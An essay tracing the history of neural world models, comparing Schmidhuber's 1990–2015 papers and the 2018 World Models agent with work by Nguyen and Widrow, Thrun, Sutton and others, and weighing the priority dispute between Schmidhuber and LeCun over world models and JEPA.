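In *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber proposed letting C learn how to use M. M is a large recurrent network that learns to compress everything the agent has observed and done. Its score is the number of bits needed to describe M plus the number needed to correct its prediction errors, so memorising noise doesn't improve the score. The method then freezes M and adds trainable connections between M and a smaller C. Through these, C can send its own signals into M and read the results. C can also cut M off from the real inputs for a while, or set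 the connections to zero and stop using M altogether.

Schmidhuber's example is a robot that has to put toys into boxes and whose M has learned from videos of people doing this. The robot's arms move differently from human arms, so C can't get the right motor commands from M's predictions. But M probably contains detectors for hands, elbows and typical movements, and C may learn to reuse them.

The argument that this should be faster than learning from scratch comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. If p is M's program and q is a solution to C's task, then K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that produces q with p already available. When p and q have much in common, that program can be far shorter than q, and a search for it should end sooner. But this reasoning relies on universal search, an idealised method that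 favours short, fast programs. Evolution or gradient descent might not find the connections that make M useful. The paper contains no experiments, and Schmidhuber accepts that C may do better to ignore M in some applications.

It also describes simpler designs, some close to the 2018 agent. An autoencoder compresses each video frame, M predicts the compressed codes, and C reads M's internal state. C may be a single linear layer or a network that learns by evolution. Schmidhuber traces the use of M's internal state to his 1991 work, in which another network took that state as input and predicted future reward.

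### What changed by 2018

| | 1990–91 | *On Learning to Think* (2015) | *World Models* (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mostly a few numbers; images in the fovea system | Any, with an autoencoder for video | Game frames compressed by V |
| M's prediction | One value per input | Expected value of each input | Probability distribution |
| How C learns | Mainly gradients through M | Evolution or other reinforcement learning | CMA-ES |
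| Does C learn inside M? | Described, but not reported in the NIPS tests | C consults M while acting in the real environment | Yes in VizDoom, no in CarRacing |
| Curiosity | Reward for M's error, later for its improvement; tested | Reward for better compression; proposed | Proposed, not tested |
| Scale | 7 units in the flip-flop task | No experiments | 4.8 million parameters in CarRacing, 6.1 million in VizDoom |

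Ha and Schmidhuber describe their method as closer to the 1990–91 systems than to the 2015 proposal, because M predicts the future step by step and C learns from those predictions. This description fits the VizDoom experiment well, and M's output that predicts death there is a counterpart to a pain unit. The CarRacing agent looks more like the simpler designs of 2015, with a small controller that takes M's state as input and is evolved in the real game.

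The largest change from 1990 is that C no longer uses M's gradients, so M could be any simulator, differentiable or not. Ha and Schmidhuber chose evolution because it is simple and general. Evolution also avoids a limit that Schmidhuber had acknowledged in the NIPS paper, that gradients through time are impractical when an action and its consequences are far apart. The first Dreamer agent uses gradients through the model, so in that respect it is closer to the 1990 algorithm than the 2018 agent is.

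The probabilistic M matters more for the dream result. A 1990-style M had no temperature to raise if C exploited it, and would probably have failed much as the nearly deterministic dream at τ = 0.1 did.

Schmidhuber's group had already evolved a network with more than a million weights to steer a simulated car from video in 2013. The group used no world model and instead searched over a compressed description of the weights, as Schmidhuber recalls in the 2015 paper. "World Models" added a learned model of a video game that was good enough to train a controller from start to finish, and it measured how well that controller then played the real game.

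On curiosity, the 2018 paper was less advanced than the work of 1991. It proposed using M's loss with the sign flipped as a bonus, which is essentially the 1990 scheme. This bonus has the same problem with noise, because M's loss stays higher for random events even when M has learned their exact probabilities. Ha and Schmidhuber also mentioned rewarding improvements in compression, which would avoid the problem.

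## Does Schmidhuber have priority for neural world models?

In *Deep Learning* (2019), a history of his lab that he was still updating in 2026, Schmidhuber writes that the concept of a world model "dates back millennia". He does not claim to have invented it, but he does claim that in 1990 "I introduced RNNs [recurrent neural networks] as general purpose world models". He also claims priority for the term "world model" for such a network, and for the idea of a curious controller that finds data for it to learn from. Several groups were working on nearly the same things in 1989 and 1990, so priority for some of these claims depends on a difference of months.

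### The idea of an internal model

Schmidhuber credits Plato with the idea that people recognise objects by internal templates, and Aristotle with the idea that they plan by manipulating mental images. A closer precursor is *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) by the psychologist Kenneth Craik, which DeSegur quotes at length in *The Eighty-Year Argument*. Craik supposes that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, with which it can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. This is already planning inside M, but in this passage Craik gives no procedure for learning the model.

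Engineers worked out much of the mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s, and Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho collected it in their textbook *Applied Optimal Control* (1969). An engineer starts with the known equations of, say, an aircraft and a first guess at the controls. The method calculates where those controls lead and scores the result, then works backwards through the equations to find how each control should change. Schmidhuber's gradients through M follow the same pattern, with a learned network in place of the equations. His best pole-balancing runs used the known equations of the cart and pole, so they are closer to this older method than to using a learned world model.

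### A neural model that trains a neural controller

By 1990 several researchers had already replaced the equations in predictive models with neural networks. Ha and Schmidhuber cite Paul Werbos's 1987 work on predictive models in reinforcement learning, and Schmidhuber's 1990 NIPS paper cites others. In Paul Munro's 1987 scheme, one network learned to predict a single reward value, and a second network learned from gradients passed back through the first. Munro's model predicted reward rather than observations, so it was not yet a world model. Michael Jordan's 1988 "forward model" was closer because it predicted the outcome of an action, so it could turn an error in the outcome into a correction to the action.

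The best-known example is Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow's simulated trailer truck. One network, the emulator, learned to predict how the truck moves in reverse. A second learned to steer it to a loading dock. After each attempt, the program passed the error in the truck's final position back through a chain of emulator copies, one for each step, and adjusted the steering network. DeSegur dates this work to a magazine article of April 1990, two months after Schmidhuber's report FKI-126-90, but Schmidhuber himself cites a 1989 version.

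Schmidhuber was not the first to train a neural controller through a neural model, and he doesn't say he was. He acknowledges systems of this kind "since 1987". His 1990 algorithm used gradients through the model, as the truck system did, although DeSegur treats the two as separate lines of work and attributes those gradients only to the truck. The two systems differed in the information available to the controller. The truck's controller received the complete state, and the program was given the truck's target position. Schmidhuber's controller, C, had only pain and pleasure signals to learn from and sometimes had to remember things it could no longer observe.

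Richard Sutton's Dyna, published the same year (1990), also learned from simulated experience. It learned a table of what each action does in each state, then practised on experience generated from the table. In Sutton's maze tests, agents that practised this way needed fewer real attempts to find a short path. Dyna used a table rather than a neural network, so it doesn't affect a claim about neural models. But it is at least as good a candidate for a forerunner of the Doom dream, because Sutton tested learning inside a model, whereas Schmidhuber's NIPS paper reports no trials of his planning procedure.

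### Recurrent networks for both M and C

Schmidhuber adds memory to the earlier systems. He writes that those systems used feedforward networks and assumed a fully observable environment, while his M and C were both recurrent. The flip-flop experiment supports this on a tiny scale.

Schmidhuber's most serious rivals for priority are Tony Robinson and Frank Fallside of Cambridge University. He credits their 1987 report with the original fixed-memory learning algorithm for fully recurrent networks that run continually, the kind he used for M and C. In 1989 they applied recurrent networks to game playing with reinforcement. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who disputes Schmidhuber's claims, lists them among those who used neural networks to learn world models before Schmidhuber, but doesn't describe their system.

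If Robinson and Fallside's system had a recurrent model that trained a recurrent controller, they were ahead of Schmidhuber by about a year. His claim holds if the system had only a recurrent controller, or if it learned without predicting its inputs. Schmidhuber does not name them among the predecessors who used feedforward networks, so his own history does not settle the question.

Sebastian Thrun, Knut Möller and Alexander Linden presented a recurrent world model at the same NIPS conference as Schmidhuber. In their paper, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, a simulated robot arm approached a rolling ball. The camera showed only the ball's current position, so the part of the model that predicted the ball's movement needed a memory.

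Their program did not rely on a trained controller alone. It took a plan of four actions, predicted the results with a chain of four copies of the model, and improved the actions by gradient descent. It minimised

E = Σₜ g(t) × (r* − r̂(t))²,

where r* is the desired reward, r̂(t) is the model's prediction for step t, and g(t) = 1.3ᵗ gives later steps more weight. After nine rounds of improvement the arm carried out the first action, and the program planned again. Because the later distances counted for more, the arm took a short cut to meet the ball instead of chasing it. Thrun and colleagues then changed the formula to reward a position directly above the ball, and the arm approached from above without any retraining.

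A second network, the "experience network", learned to imitate the finished plans so that the next search could start from a good guess. Its inputs were the current state and the model's context units, which hold the model's memory. In the 2018 agent, C likewise receives M's hidden state, h. Schmidhuber traces his use of M's internal state to 1991, so Thrun and colleagues were probably a little ahead of him on this point. But unlike Schmidhuber's early C, their experience network had no memory of its own and relied on the model's.

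Thrun and colleagues also ran into a problem that affects any system of this type. In pole balancing, the reward depends only on whether the pole has fallen. The better a network learns such a sharp boundary, the flatter its output is everywhere else, and the gradient disappears. They therefore used one network to predict and a second, deliberately smoother one to supply the gradients. With four steps of look-ahead, the pole stayed up for more than 20,000 steps from most starting positions. They cite Munro, Jordan and Andrew Barto for their model's training method and do not cite Schmidhuber, so the two groups may well have arrived at recurrent models independently.

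### The term "world model"

According to DeSegur, Schmidhuber claims in a March 2026 technical note, *Who invented JEPA?*, that FKI-126-90 was the first paper to use "world model" for a neural network that predicts. The claim has to be restricted to neural networks because Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson had used the term in 1971 for the sets of logical statements that their planning program STRIPS searched through.

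If the phrase was in the report's original February version, Schmidhuber used it about nine months before Thrun and colleagues put it in the title of their NIPS paper. If he added it in the November revision, they used it at about the same time. In his history, Schmidhuber says only that he used the term in 1990, so settling this would require a copy of the February version.

I would not make much depend on the answer.

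Nguyen and Widrow used the term "emulator", Jordan used "forward model", and Schmidhuber and Thrun's group both also used "model network". These networks all did much the same job.

### Curiosity

Schmidhuber's claim to priority is strongest for curiosity. In his summary of the 1990 system, "C simply tried to maximize the prediction error minimized by M". Other builders of neural models mostly relied on random exploration. Thrun and colleagues, for example, suggest adding a small random number to the planned action if the world is unknown. In the abstract of his 1991 paper on curious model-building, Schmidhuber criticises earlier systems for using "ad-hoc methods (like random search)" to train the world model.

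Other researchers worked on similar ideas outside neural networks. Paul Scott and Shaul Markovitch's program DIDO (1989) chose experiences where its uncertainty was greatest, and Sutton gave one version of Dyna a bonus for taking actions it had not tried for a long time. Neither rewarded a controller for the errors of a neural predictor or for reducing those errors.

In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber also argues that this scheme contains the principle of GANs, which learn to generate data by having two networks compete. He separately claims credit for the first transformer variant.

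### The dispute with Yann LeCun

In June 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted a position paper that put a learned world model at the centre of a plan for more capable AI. Schmidhuber responded with a critique, saying in its title that the paper "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015".

LeCun replied on OpenReview, where he had posted the paper. In the reply, which DeSegur quotes, he traces differentiable world models to optimal control and trainable ones to system identification, the engineering practice of estimating a system's equations from measurements. For neural world models, he names Jordan, Widrow, Robinson and Fallside, Kumpati Narendra and Werbos, "all predating your own work". "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen," he wrote on LinkedIn in April 2026, after a complaint that he had left Schmidhuber out of a lecture at Brown University.

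DeSegur's essay is unreliable on some technical points (it describes the 2018 model as predicting reward, for example), but the position it attributes to LeCun fits his interviews. LeCun is right about world models in general. His list is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about recurrent networks, which only Robinson and Fallside's work seems to seriously challenge.

The other part of the dispute concerns the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. It encodes two related inputs, such as a video and its continuation, and learns to predict the second encoding from the first. Because it doesn't have to reconstruct the second input, the encoders can drop unpredictable details, such as leaves moving in the wind.

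Schmidhuber calls this "essentially identical" to predictability maximization (PMAX), which he and his student Daniel Prelinger developed in 1992. PMAX gives two networks different but related inputs and trains them to produce representations that match or predict each other. Its loss combines the mismatch between the representations with a penalty for discarding too much information. The penalty keeps the networks from giving the same output for every input.

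The resemblance is close, and PMAX deserves a citation in papers on JEPA. In a post reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, Schmidhuber adds that Michal Valko, who led the team behind a related 2020 method, BYOL, praised PMAX and listed its similarities to later work. But PMAX was not the only method of its kind. Schmidhuber compares it on a stereo vision task with Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton's IMAX, which also made two networks agree about related inputs. The stereo task involved no actions, so this experiment is evidence about learning representations, not about world models for agents.

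LeCun joked in reply that he had invented everything, because as a schoolboy he had written down f(x) = 0 and every theory is a special case of it. He has a fair point about very general claims, but PMAX and JEPA share much more than an equation that fits anything. LeCun doesn't seem to regard JEPA as wholly new, at least judging by a headline saying that it did not come out of nowhere. The headline is from 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese account of his September 2026 lecture at the computer-vision conference ECCV.

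### Publishing an idea and making it work

The dispute over dates reflects a disagreement about what deserves credit. In the 2022 ZDNET interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun described a chain of steps: having an idea, getting it to work on a toy problem, getting it to work on a real one, explaining why it works, and deploying it. He said "It's easy to do flag-planting, it's much harder to make a contribution," and accused Schmidhuber of wanting all the credit for the first step.

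Schmidhuber denied this in a reply that ZDNET added to the interview. He wrote that "the inventor of an important method should get credit for inventing it", and that whoever popularises it should get credit for that. LeCun had also said that he claimed no priority for most of the paper. Schmidhuber objected because LeCun had elsewhere listed his "main original contributions".

LeCun's standard explains why the 2018 paper mattered. Ha and Schmidhuber had to find out that a dream needs randomness before a controller trained in it will work in the real game. Nobody could have learned that from the 1990 reports, so "popularising" is a poor word for this work. Schmidhuber's early papers also did more than lay claim to an idea. The flip-flop and pole experiments reached LeCun's second step, as did the truck and Thrun's robot arm. Going further would have been very hard on the computers of the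 time. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier makes this point in defence of the early work, but also defends the engineers who later made such ideas usable.

LeCun doesn't keep to his own standard, either. When he says that Jordan and Widrow came before Schmidhuber, he is arguing from dates of publication, not from who got world models to work at scale.

### What Ha took from the earlier papers

Ha described his debt to Schmidhuber at a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026. According to the report by Sakana AI (2026), the company Ha co-founded and runs, he was working on the car-racing task when he went back through earlier research and found Schmidhuber's series of papers from *Making the World Differentiable* to *On Learning to Think*. He learned from them to divide an agent into a controller, C, and a world model, M. He and Schmidhuber then wrote the 2018 paper together.

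This is good evidence of influence, but it can't establish priority. Ha could have found much the same division in Nguyen and Widrow's paper, which calls the two parts the "controller" and the "emulator". The papers he did read also contained ideas that their truck system lacked, including recurrent networks, curiosity and the 2015 proposal for a small controller that reads M's internal state.

Ha now has a business reason to praise Schmidhuber's early work. Schmidhuber became Sakana AI's chief scientific advisor in September 2026, and Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), which announced the appointment, invites job applicants to work with "the original pioneers of World Models". Three months earlier, Ha had written an admiring preface to Ha and Schmidhuber's *Munich 1991* (2026), a history of the group's work. But Ha had acknowledged the early work before the company was founded in 2023.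 "World Models" (2018) already described itself as a distillation of Schmidhuber's papers of 1990–2015, although Schmidhuber co-wrote it.
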